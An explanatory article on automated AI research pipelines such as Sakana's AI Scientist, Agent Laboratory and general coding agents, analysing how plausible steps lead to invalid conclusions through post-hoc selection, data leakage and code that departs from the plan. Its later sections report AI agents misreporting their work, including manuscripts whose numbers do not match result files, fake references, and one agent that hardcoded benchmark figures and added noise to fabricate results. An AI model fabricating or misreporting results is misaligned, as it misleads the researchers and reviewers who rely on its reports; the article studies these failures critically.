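# Automated AI research pipelines: plausible steps and invalid conclusions

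## What an automated research pipeline does and what makes its conclusion valid

An automated research pipeline is a system of language-model agents that carries a study from idea to finished paper with little or no human help. Much of the literature calls these pipelines "AI scientist systems". A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, including computer code. It becomes an agent when other software lets it run commands, read the output and continue from there. Most pipelines work on machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. Several groups have built such pipelines since 2024. Other researchers have examined the resulting papers and found some in which each step looks reasonable but the conclusion does not hold.

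### The main systems

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that covers a machine-learning study from start to finish for less than $15 a paper. It needs a human-written code template for each topic, and researchers at the University of Siegen later tested it independently. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) drops the template and replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a search over many versions of the code. One paper generated by this second version passed peer review at a conference workshop. The Tokyo company Sakana AI led both projects, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes both.

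*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that starts from a human's idea and can either run alone or stop for human comments at each stage. By 2026 some evaluators were using general coding agents instead of a purpose-built pipeline. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three such agents do the entire research process with only short guidelines: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (running K2.5). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated one of their two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol.

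### The stages, followed through one small study

To illustrate the stages, suppose a pipeline receives the topic "text classification" and a file of 1,000 messages from a company's customers that a clerk has marked as urgent or not urgent.

The pipeline begins with an idea, in this example that a classifier (a program that sorts messages into the two groups) learns better if it is trained on short messages first and long ones later. In the first AI Scientist, an idea is a structured record with a title, a hypothesis, a plan of experiments and the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then uses this record to search Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds, and discards the idea if it is too close to published work. In Agent Laboratory the idea is already fixed, so the search instead collects summaries for the planning agents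 to use. In the example, the search finds papers on ordering training data but none about message length, so the pipeline keeps the idea.

Next, an agent turns the plan into code. If the program crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times per experiment in the first AI Scientist. A program that passes this stage runs but may still be wrong. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of 102 scientific programming tasks. Counting the best of three attempts, one Claude configuration produced a program that ran 92.2% of the time and a correct solution 32.4% of the time.

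The experiment stage runs the program and saves the numbers and charts. The first AI Scientist writes notes after each experiment, in the style of a laboratory journal, and uses them to plan the next one. The second version builds a tree in which each node holds one version of the experiment with its code, output and charts. A node counts as "non-buggy" once its code has run and a model that reads images has found no fault in its charts. In the example, the pipeline tries twenty versions of the ordering idea, such as shortest first and shortest first in the opening rounds only, and passes on all twenty sets of results.

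A person or program must then choose among them. In the second version of the AI Scientist, a language model compares the nodes at the end of each of four experimental stages and picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. Agent Laboratory uses a language model to score each program between 0 and 1 for how well its code and output fit the plan, and keeps the highest-scoring programs. In the example, one of the twenty versions classifies 86% of messages correctly, against 80% for a classifier trained on the messages in random order. That version goes forward, and the other nineteen remain in the trace log, the record of what the pipeline did and in what order.

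In the writing stage, the first AI Scientist gives its agent the notes and charts and tells it to fill in an empty conference template section by section, using only real results and real citations. In the example, the agent produces a tidy four-page paper that reports 86% against 80%.

The last step is an automated review, in which a language model grades the paper by a conference's guidelines. Lu and colleagues tested their reviewer on papers from 2025 for which they knew a leading conference's decisions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, about what human reviewers achieve when measured against one another. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected.

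### Terms for judging the result

Machine-learning researchers divide their data before they start. In the example, the classifier learns from 600 messages, called the training set. The researcher compares the twenty versions on another 200, the validation set, and picks one. The researcher then measures the chosen version once on the last 200, the test set. A version picked for its validation score is picked partly for its luck with those messages, so only messages that weren't used for training or for picking a version give a fair measurement.

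Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences how a model is trained or selected. For example, a customer might send the same complaint twice, with one copy landing in the training set and the other in the test set. The classifier can then label the test copy correctly because it memorized the training copy, so its score overstates how well it would do on new mail.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if there were in fact no effect. On the 200 test messages, 86% against 80% means 172 correct answers against 160. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 30 messages, with the new one right on 21 and the old one right on 9. If the ordering made no difference, each of the 30 would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of 21 or more heads in 30 tosses is about 0.02, and this is the p-value. Many fields call a result statistically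 significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

A false positive is a result that passes a significance threshold even though no effect exists. For example, a paper contains a false positive if it reports that ordering messages by length improves a classifier, with p = 0.02, when the ordering has no effect.

### How acceptable steps lead to a false result

A step is plausible if a competent reader who sees only that step would accept it. A conclusion is valid if the evidence actually gathered supports it as broadly as the paper states it. The example can have a plausible step at every stage and still reach an invalid conclusion.

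Suppose that ordering by length has no effect, and that the pipeline measured all twenty versions on the test set and kept the best one. A reader checks the study piece by piece. The idea is sensible and the search was adequate. The code does what the plan describes, the classifier learned only from the training messages, and no message appears in two sets. The 86% figure matches the result file, and the arithmetic behind the p-value is correct.

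But the value of 0.02 applies to a version that somebody picked before seeing its score. If each of twenty versions has a 2% chance of reaching such a gap by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 35%, assuming the comparisons are independent. That figure is only a rough guide, because all twenty versions are tested on the same 200 messages, so the comparisons are not quite independent. On 200 fresh messages, the winning version would most likely score near 80% again. Choosing what to report after seeing which results look best is an error called post-hoc selection.

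A careful reader with the full log might recognize the choice by test score as a bad step. Seen alone, though, "continue with the best-scoring version" looks normal, because competent engineers routinely do this with a validation set. Whether it is harmless depends on which messages were used to compute the score, a choice made at an earlier stage, and on what the paper later claims about the score. Existing pipelines carry this risk. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that the component that selects among experiments has access to test results in both Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist.

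Repeating the experiment does not necessarily help either. The second AI Scientist reruns its selected experiments with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and reports the average and spread of the results. New seeds change how the classifier learns but not the 200 test messages, so any luck the winner had with those messages remains.

A conclusion can also be invalid because it is too broad. Even if the six-point improvement had been real, it would support only a claim about urgent mail at one company. A paper titled "Short-to-long ordering improves text classification" would still claim more than its evidence shows.

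### Three ways to evaluate a pipeline

Some evaluators fix a metric in advance and let a program check it. MLE-bench gives agents 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle and scores their predictions against hidden answers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. In the invented study, a hidden test set would have exposed the false gain immediately, provided that the pipeline could not query it twenty times. These tests are limited because someone else has already chosen the question and the measure of success. The scoring program also does not check whether a paper's claims follow from the score.

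An evaluator can introduce selection by counting only the best of several runs. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, reached medal level on MLE-bench in 16.9% of single attempts, and in 34.1% of cases when it had eight attempts and needed only one success. For this reason, *1GC-7RC* (2026), a comparison of seven coding agents on machine-learning tasks, bases its main results on the mean of five runs and puts the best run in an appendix.

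Blind peer review suits open-ended research better, because the pipeline has to find its own question and argue for its own answer. Reviewers, who don't know who or what wrote the paper, can object to a weak design or an inflated title. But they have only a few hours and usually no log of the pipeline's work, so in the example they would see one comparison with a low p-value and not the other nineteen. Their decisions are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An acceptance also doesn't show how many papers a developer generated before one was accepted.

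Replacing the human reviewer with a model makes review cheaper but, so far, less able to tell good papers from bad. In a study by Schmidgall and colleagues using models from 2024, automated reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human readers gave them 3.8. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a more recent reviewing agent to score 117 papers by coding agents. It rated Claude Code's papers level with the average human submission to ICLR 2025, another leading conference. However, the same agent barely separated good human papers from bad ones. Its scores for accepted and rejected submissions differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

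The remaining approach is for an expert to inspect the paper together with its artifacts (the code, result files and logs from the run). The inspector can check whether a reported number appears in the result files, whether the code implements the method the paper describes, and how many runs went unreported. In the example, the inspector would discover the unreported runs from the twenty entries in the log.

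The 117 papers give no clear measure of how much the artifacts add. Scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower when reviewing agents could open the files, but a different reviewer had scored the manuscripts alone. Luo and colleagues made the cleaner comparison. They asked one language model to spot four kinds of methodological flaw, using sets where half the projects had the flaw. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, with the paper alone and 74% with logs and code, though it still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

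Inspection this deep takes so much work that Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers. In their design, which they call a shadow evaluation, researchers with unpublished papers graded an agent's attempt at the research question they had studied themselves. The graders had already reached their own answers and knew that a machine had done the work, and either fact could bias their grades.

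Even when the artifacts are complete, the log records only what happened. If the pipeline had looked at the messages, picked a single ordering rule that seemed to suit them and run it once, the log would show one run and one result, but not which rule the pipeline would have picked if the messages had been different.

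## Sakana's AI Scientist tested at the University of Siegen

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) describes a test of the first AI Scientist by three researchers with no affiliation with Sakana. Joeran Beel and Moritz Baumgart work at the University of Siegen in Germany, and Min-Yen Kan works at the National University of Singapore. Their collaboration grew out of Beel's research visit to Singapore in October 2024, according to *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a page by Kan's research group, WING. When they posted their study in February 2025, the paper on the first AI Scientist had more than 100 citations, but some of the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had never run it. SIGIR Forum, a journal on information retrieval (the science behind search engines), published the study in its June 2025 issue as *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*.

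### The task

Users of the first AI Scientist supply a few example ideas and a code template, which must be a working program in a special format. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, wrote the program in about 15 hours. It trains a recommender system that predicts how many stars a person would give a film. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a public collection of 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films.

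The program uses a method called FunkSVD. The ratings can be laid out in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, in which about 6% of the cells hold a rating. FunkSVD gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. During training, it goes through the known ratings and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to bring the prediction closer to the real rating. This is a form of stochastic gradient descent.

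The error measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Lower is better, and a program that always missed by exactly one star would have an RMSE of 1.

The researchers instructed the system to find new ways to make this program more energy-efficient. They supplied two example ideas, and the system generated ten more. It used the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model.

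### A "novel" label for all twelve ideas

The system checks novelty using the titles, abstracts and citation counts of up to ten Semantic Scholar results per query. It labeled all twelve ideas "novel", although Beel and colleagues name four that researchers already knew. One was micro-batching, in which the program updates its parameters after a small group of ratings instead of after each one. In earlier trials, the system had occasionally labeled an idea as known.

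The clearest mistake concerned e-fold cross-validation, one of the two example ideas. Beel and Baumgart had co-written papers on this method in 2024. Semantic Scholar listed papers that use the exact term, but the finished manuscript cited none of them. Beel and colleagues think the likely cause is that the system matches keywords and does not compare the content of papers. Keyword matching alone can't explain the mistake, because a search for "e-fold cross-validation" should have found those papers. The system may have searched for the wrong words or misread the results.

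A wrong novelty label doesn't make an experiment's result false. It only undermines the claim that the method is new.

### Crashes and small edits

Five of the twelve experiments never produced a working program. The system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code until it ran out of attempts. These failures wasted computing time but couldn't mislead readers, because the system wrote no papers about them. The seven experiments that finished pose a greater risk.

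Beel and colleagues also measured how much the code grew. The original program had 6,260 characters. The first round of editing added 529 on average, or about 8%, while the fourth and fifth added only 66 and 21. They see this as a sign that the system adapts its methods very little. But the measure is crude because it records only the net change in length, and replacing a 2 with a 3 can change an entire experiment without changing the length.

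### The e-fold experiment

Cross-validation measures how well an algorithm works without changing the algorithm. In the common form, k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains the algorithm on all but one, and measures its error on the fold left out. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been left out once, then averages the k errors to estimate the algorithm's error. With ten folds, the researcher has to train the algorithm ten times.

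E-fold cross-validation saves some of that work by stopping once the estimate has settled, so it uses e folds instead of all k. Another Siegen student, Nick Petker, later tested it with 14 algorithms on six datasets. According to a course page by Beel's research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), the method typically stopped after 5.88 of ten folds and saved around 40% of the computation. In more than 95% of cases, its estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval (the margin of uncertainty) of the full procedure.

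At best, then, e-fold gives the same estimate for less work. Suppose the errors on five folds are 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97. The average over all five is 0.95, while the average over the first two is 0.94. The second average is lower because the first two folds happened to contain ratings that were easier to predict, not because the recommender improved.

The AI Scientist planned to test e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2, so the experiment could not show the effect of changing e. The system also failed to re-run the baseline, ordinary k-fold cross-validation, so the e-fold results had no proper comparison. Even so, e-fold came out as the better method. In the first version of *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel and colleagues suggest that the apparent gain came from statistical noise or a badly executed baseline.

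A reader who checked this study one step at a time would have found little to object to at first. Specialists had supplied a reasonable idea, and the literature search had reported no earlier work. Testing four neighboring values is a normal way to study a setting. The program ran without crashing, and a line of code that sets e to 2 looks ordinary to someone who doesn't have the plan at hand. The results favored the new method, as they do in most machine-learning papers, and a manuscript that reports an advantage is consistent with such results.

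Two of these steps still had faults that a closer look would have caught, whereas every step in the customer-message example passed inspection. Comparing the code with the plan would have shown that e never changed, and checking the source of the k-fold figures would have shown that the system had not re-run the baseline. A reader who understood the purpose of cross-validation could have rejected the conclusion without opening any files, because e-fold by design cannot outperform k-fold.

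The system had no step that would prompt such a check. It repairs code automatically when it gets an error message, and a program that uses the same value of e every time doesn't produce one. The results therefore went into the system's notes and then into the manuscript, like any others.

### An "energy-efficient" method that saved one second

Another of the seven manuscripts presents its algorithm as energy-efficient. The evidence is a lower RMSE and a training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, but memory use increased.

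None of this shows that the algorithm saves energy. RMSE measures accuracy, and the one-second saving is less than 1%. The manuscript doesn't discuss whether that saving exceeds the normal variation between runs, and it doesn't account for the extra memory, which might cancel out any saving. It also doesn't explain why a method designed to save energy should predict ratings more accurately, when Beel and colleagues would have expected the opposite.

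Every number in this case may be correct, but they don't justify the conclusion "energy-efficient". A reader who keeps the research goal in mind can spot this error from the manuscript alone.

Beel and colleagues mention similar inconsistencies in other experiments and point readers to their code repository for more examples. They do not count how many of the seven conclusions were invalid, so their study shows that the pipeline can produce invalid conclusions but not how often it does.

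### The finished manuscripts

The seven manuscripts were six to eight pages long, and six of them had tables or charts. Four contained incorrect or invented numbers in both the experimental settings and the performance figures. The results sections gave no confidence intervals or p-values. Four manuscripts also had visible defects such as missing figures, repeated material or the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

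The papers had a median of five references, with a range of two to nine. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Beel and colleagues expect a reputable conference would reject all of these papers, but they think an undergraduate might pass a course with one if the instructor didn't look closely at the code or experiments.

The whole set cost $42 in language model fees, or $6 per manuscript. Not counting installation, people spent about 25 hours writing the template, thinking of example ideas and reviewing the output, or roughly 3.5 hours per manuscript. Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, mistakes the 3.5 hours for the time the system needs to do the research.

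### The built-in reviewer

The first AI Scientist's own reviewer works from the extracted text of a paper and can't interpret figures or tables. It recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts.

The reviewer's reasons had little to do with the worst problems. It often complained that the research used a single small dataset, which was true, but the Siegen researchers' own template had caused this. It also raised some fair concerns about weak theoretical justification and possible bias. But it overlooked missing sections, repeated text and faulty results, and according to Beel and colleagues, it identified none of the truly serious flaws they had found.

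The rejections are also weak evidence that the reviewer could recognize bad work. Beel and colleagues gave it ten papers by humans, of which human reviewers had accepted five and rejected five. It rejected nine and accepted only one, which the human reviewers had rejected. (These counts imply that it rejected all five papers the human reviewers had accepted, although the study reports four.) A reviewer that rejected nine papers in ten at random would reject all seven AI-written manuscripts about 48% of the time. The later automated reviewer from the same developers was too lenient instead, accepting about half of the papers that a conference had rejected.

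### A student's replication

In 2025 Artur Papoyan, a student at Siegen, repeated the test for a machine-learning course. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan used the same version of GPT-4o, the same film ratings and a similar program, and also asked for better energy efficiency.

| | Beel and colleagues | Papoyan |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments attempted | 12 | 8 |
| Experiments that failed | 5 (42%) | 3 (38%) |
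| Known ideas with a "novel" label | all 4 that the study names | 4 of 5 |
| Finished papers | 7 | 5 |
| Median number of references | 5 | 4 |
| Papers with wrong or invented numbers | 4 | not reported |
| Model fees per paper | $6 | about €9 |

The failure rates are close, but with so few experiments the true rates could differ considerably. Papoyan also found outdated references and, in several papers, file names where the charts should have been. The replication is not fully independent because it came from a course run by Beel's group and used almost the same setup.

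It also adds less on validity. Papoyan doesn't report how many papers contained wrong numbers or how the built-in reviewer assessed them. He read all five papers in full, and each described a method that saved time, reduced energy use or improved accuracy. He criticizes them for unexplained settings and for the lack of confidence intervals or repeated runs, but his summaries mostly accept the reported gains. One paper, for example, presents a rule for ending training early that supposedly saves energy and lowers the RMSE. Beel and colleagues found the same combination of benefits suspicious in the 115-second algorithm. Without repeated runs, neither Papoyan nor any other reader could tell whether the gain was real.

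### Limits of the evidence and Sakana's position

Both Siegen tests used one small dataset, one research topic and one language model from May 2024. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that their single template and fixed example ideas may limit how far the results generalize. A richer template might have led to better experiments, and a newer model would probably have crashed less often.

Sakana does not appear to have responded publicly to the Siegen experiments. The closest thing to a reply is second-hand and concerns plagiarism. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by language models, and the experts found it in 24% of them. The Intelligent Systems Group reports, in a blog post about a Nature feature on this subject, that the AI Scientist's developers defended many of the missing citations as omissions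 that human authors also commonly make. That defense doesn't address an experiment in which the code departs from the plan.

The developers admit to such faults in general terms. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, experimental errors and a lack of methodological rigor among their systems' common failures. Sakana AI repeated some of these limitations when it announced the Nature paper in March 2026, but did not mention the Siegen study.

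Beel and colleagues describe the system's weaknesses as "technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers", but in the same paper they call its inability to assess its own results a fundamental limitation. Their optimism was justified for the crashes, since coding agents in 2026 can complete all the engineering for a study. It is harder to justify for the e-fold error, because code can run perfectly and still test the wrong thing.

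Lu and colleagues similarly expect many coding and debugging problems to disappear soon, but warn that models' tendency to be confidently wrong has been difficult to fix and could persist. They also report that papers from newer models receive higher scores, but those scores come from their automated reviewer. At Siegen, an earlier reviewer of this type missed the central error in the e-fold manuscript.

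## AI-written papers in peer review

Beel and colleagues expected any reputable conference to reject the Siegen manuscripts. In 2025 Yamada and colleagues, who developed the second AI Scientist, submitted three of its manuscripts for human review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organizers' consent. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and unexpected failures. It accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

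### Three submissions and how the developers chose them

The workshop received 43 submissions, including the three from the AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

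The developers then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed with the organizers in advance, because researchers have not yet settled on rules for publishing machine-written work. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, gives the score correctly, but its title is misleading because the workshop never published the paper.

No human edited the code, results or text of the three manuscripts, but the developers chose among the system's outputs. The system proposed about forty ideas, and the developers picked three. They ran the pipeline several times on each idea and submitted the manuscript they judged best for each. According to Lu and colleagues, one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea. For a paper on crop pests, which the workshop rejected, the developers also downloaded the dataset by hand and cut it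 to a tenth of its size.

Yamada and colleagues don't report how many finished manuscripts they set aside. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit, and they say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review. It did, but the experiment doesn't give a success rate for the pipeline. Even after this selection, only one of the three manuscripts was accepted, compared with two for an average set of three at this workshop, but three papers are too few to conclude much from the difference.

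### The accepted paper

The paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a program that has learned to compute 3+4 and 7×2 should also be able to compute 3×2. The pipeline trained a small neural network to compute such expressions. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. This one was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory, called the hidden state, after each symbol.

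Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. The pipeline added a penalty to this number:

L_total = L_main + λ × L_comp

Here L_main is the ordinary error, and L_comp is the average squared change in the hidden state from one symbol to the next. The penalty's weight, λ, is usually 0.1. The hypothesis was that smaller changes would lead the network to build its answers out of reusable parts.

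The results didn't support this. Without the penalty, the network answered about 84% of the test expressions correctly, and larger penalties left that figure unchanged or lowered it. The manuscript concludes that such a penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalization.

### The developers' check of the code and data

According to the manuscript, the pipeline trained the network on 1,000 random expressions and tested it on 200 others "not seen during training". But the code didn't prevent overlap between the two sets. It built each expression from an operator and two numbers from 1 to 9, so there were only 81 possible expressions per operator, or 162 for addition and multiplication together. When Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times, they found that on average about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

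The real overlap was probably much larger. In 1,000 random draws from 162 expressions, a given expression has about a 0.2% chance of never coming up. The training set would contain nearly every expression, so nearly every test question would be a repeat. Yamada and colleagues don't explain how they counted, but they may have counted each distinct test expression only once. Two hundred random draws contain about 115 distinct expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57.5%.

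This is data leakage, and it leaves the paper's main conclusion unsupported, though the conclusion may still be true. The experiment was supposed to measure performance on new combinations, but the test contained hardly any, so a penalty that helped with them could have shown no benefit.

Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, so a reader may question whether the gain is real. Readers are less likely to question a paper that reports no gain, even though the cause could be a faulty test rather than a useless method.

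The developers found a second mismatch between the paper and the code, which meant that the pipeline tested a different method from the one described. The paper's formula for the penalty refers to the hidden state, but the code applies the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM reads it. This pushes the representations of "3", "+" and "4" toward one another, making the symbols harder to tell apart.

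A third problem, visible without the code, is that an appendix to the manuscript contradicts its own chart. According to the text, adding attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh all parts of the expression when it answers, made little difference to accuracy. But the chart next to it shows 100% for the version with attention, well above the plain LSTM. Yamada and colleagues repeated the comparison with numbers from 10 to 19. The version with attention scored 56% and the plain LSTM 0%, so they concluded that the original task had been too easy for the stronger network.

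### What the workshop reviewers noticed

Yamada and colleagues had permission to publish two of the three reviews. Neither reviewer mentioned the overlap or the contradictory chart. The one who gave a 7 repeated the manuscript's description of the penalty as acting on the hidden state, and suggested testing a network with attention, although the appendix already contained such a test. The other gave a 6 and reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

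The reviewers were harsher on a manuscript about the effect of mislabeled training data. It claims that temperature scaling, a technique for correcting overconfident predictions, brought only limited improvements, but the code defines this technique and never uses it. Yamada and colleagues think the writing stage drew on the plans and the code without detecting that the experiment had never been run. One reviewer complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, found missing references and unreadable figures, and called the paper a late draft. Both published reviews scored it 3.

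In these two cases, the reviewers caught defects visible in the manuscripts and missed a more damaging one in the code. Two papers can't establish a general pattern, but this outcome is to be expected when reviewers judge a manuscript without checking how the authors generated the data.

The developers assess the accepted paper generously, calling it "technically sound" and a borderline accept for a workshop, though not good enough for the main conference. They also acknowledge that the overlap could seriously affect the reliability of the results, which is hard to reconcile with "technically sound". But outsiders know about these faults only because the developers published the code, their own criticisms and the two rejected papers. Yamada and colleagues concede in an abstract for the same workshop that checking the system's output takes a lot of time.

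### Failure modes and the automated reviewer

In their 2026 Nature paper, Lu and colleagues give a longer list of weaknesses: incorrect implementations, experimental errors, a lack of rigor, naive or underdeveloped ideas, duplicate figures, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. The list doesn't specifically mention leakage between training and test data, although "errors in experimental implementation" could include it.

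Some of these faults may be less common with newer models. For the workshop papers, the system wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used GPT-4o for feedback. The version described in Nature uses Claude Sonnet 4 to write code and OpenAI's o3 to criticize it. The developers did not submit papers from this version to a second workshop.

Instead, they rely on their automated reviewer to measure progress. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five independent reviews of a paper and combines them into one decision. They claim it performs on par with human reviewers, based on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which about 10% of submissions went to two committees. They use one committee's decisions as the reference and measure human performance by how well the other committee's decisions match them.

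| | Human committee | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 63% |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% |

Human reviewers and the automated reviewer have the same balanced accuracy because their error rates are roughly reversed. Humans reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the automated reviewer accepts many that a committee would reject. The developers acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the automated reviewer judged ICLR papers and the humans judged NeurIPS papers.

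This difference matters most when good papers are rare. Suppose a pipeline writes 100 papers, of which a committee would accept 10. At the rates in the table, human reviewers would pass about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the others. The automated reviewer would pass about 8 good papers and 47 others. About 15% of the automated reviewer's selections would be good, compared with 25% of the human reviewers' selections.

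This reviewer gives higher scores to papers from newer models, and scores also rise with more computing time. But the reviewer receives only the finished PDF, so a higher score could reflect clearer writing as well as sounder experiments.

### 117 papers by general coding agents

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) covers a larger sample and more recent models. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code 13 computer-science topics each, with three attempts per topic. They also collected 102 papers from the company Analemma's Fully Automated Research System (FARS). FARS reportedly cost $104,000 to run, or about $1,040 per paper, compared with about $9 per paper for the three coding agents.

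For comparison with human work, Zhang and colleagues took 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions to ICLR 2025. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper from 0 to 10. Its reviews don't include an accept-or-reject verdict, so they read each review and decided whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept. They counted phrases such as "borderline accept" and "accept with revision" as acceptances.

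| Papers | Number | Average score | Accepted by the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41.0% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 21.6% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 12.8% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5.1% |

Claude Code's papers have a higher average score than the rejected human papers but a lower acceptance rate. With only 39 papers, the 11-point gap in acceptance could be due to chance. The gaps for FARS, Codex and Kimi Code are too large to be explained by chance.

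The reviewer is also lenient toward human-written papers. If it had judged the usual mix of submissions to ICLR, it would have accepted about 60%, nearly twice the conference's actual rate. Its standard for acceptance is therefore low, yet it rejected most of the agents' papers.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the artifacts of all 117 agent papers, with two researchers assessing each paper. The reported results or settings did not match the files in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The researchers also found fake or seriously incorrect references in 36% of Claude Code's papers, 8% of Codex's and 72% of Kimi Code's.

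Codex's better record came partly from attempting less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and it often presented its work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of Codex's papers too limited to support much of a conclusion, for example because they used one small dataset. Giving Codex much more powerful hardware did not improve its scores, which suggests that the weakness is in how it designs experiments, not in a lack of computing power.

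The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers reaches the standard of a top conference. They knew that agents had written the papers, and they did not submit any of them to a conference. But the mismatches don't depend on taste, because finding them only requires checking whether the reported numbers appear in the result files.

### Two papers that disagree with their files

Claude Code wrote one of the more convincing papers in the collection. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, improve code in a series of passes, and the paper examines whether repeating or reordering those passes makes a difference. It reports results on 87 test programs, but the artifacts support the results for only 20. The findings may hold for those 20.

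The automated reviewer that saw only the manuscript gave this paper 5.60, level with the average accepted human paper. Three other reviewing agents could open the files and were told to compare every number in the tables with the results and reject papers with mismatches. They gave it an average of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers averaged higher. Giving reviewers the files and explicitly telling them to check the numbers therefore didn't ensure a low score.

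A paper by Kimi Code, which proposes a way for an image-recognition model to adapt to new conditions while in use, has a more basic fault. Its code contains benchmark figures that the agent typed in beforehand, and it generates "results" by adding random variation to them. The published numbers match the typed-in figures almost exactly. The paper also describes analyses for which the files contain no code or logs. The three reviewing agents with file access gave the paper an average score of 2.67, while the reviewer without access gave it 4.40.

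The random variation makes this fabrication harder to spot from the manuscript, because real experiments also vary from run to run. A reader who opened the code could recognize the fabrication quickly. The problem in the compiler paper takes more work to find, because its experiments were run and the reader has to count how many test programs they covered.

### What an acceptance can show

Acceptance in blind review is evidence that experts found a manuscript clear, relevant and credible enough for their venue. The reviewers of the workshop paper did not know its origin, so its acceptance is a real achievement for a pipeline. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the experiments took place as described, because reviewers rarely see the artifacts from them.

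Acceptance also depends a good deal on luck. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees disagreed on 27% of the papers they both judged, according to figures given by Lu and colleagues.

A developer who can submit many papers benefits from this luck. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 17% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted ten papers, each with an independent 17% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be about 84%. An announcement that mentioned only the accepted paper would hide the other submissions. The AI Scientist's developers avoided this by reporting all three submissions and stating that they had used no other venue. But readers still don't know how many manuscripts the developers discarded before submitting.

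### The comparison with human papers

The main argument for using peer review as a test is that human papers pass through the same filter. Human authors also choose their best work to submit, reviewers rarely check their code either, and a human paper can be accepted because of a lucky choice of committee. Lu and colleagues call blind review "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of their system. On this view, it would be unfair to require code inspection only for machine-written papers.

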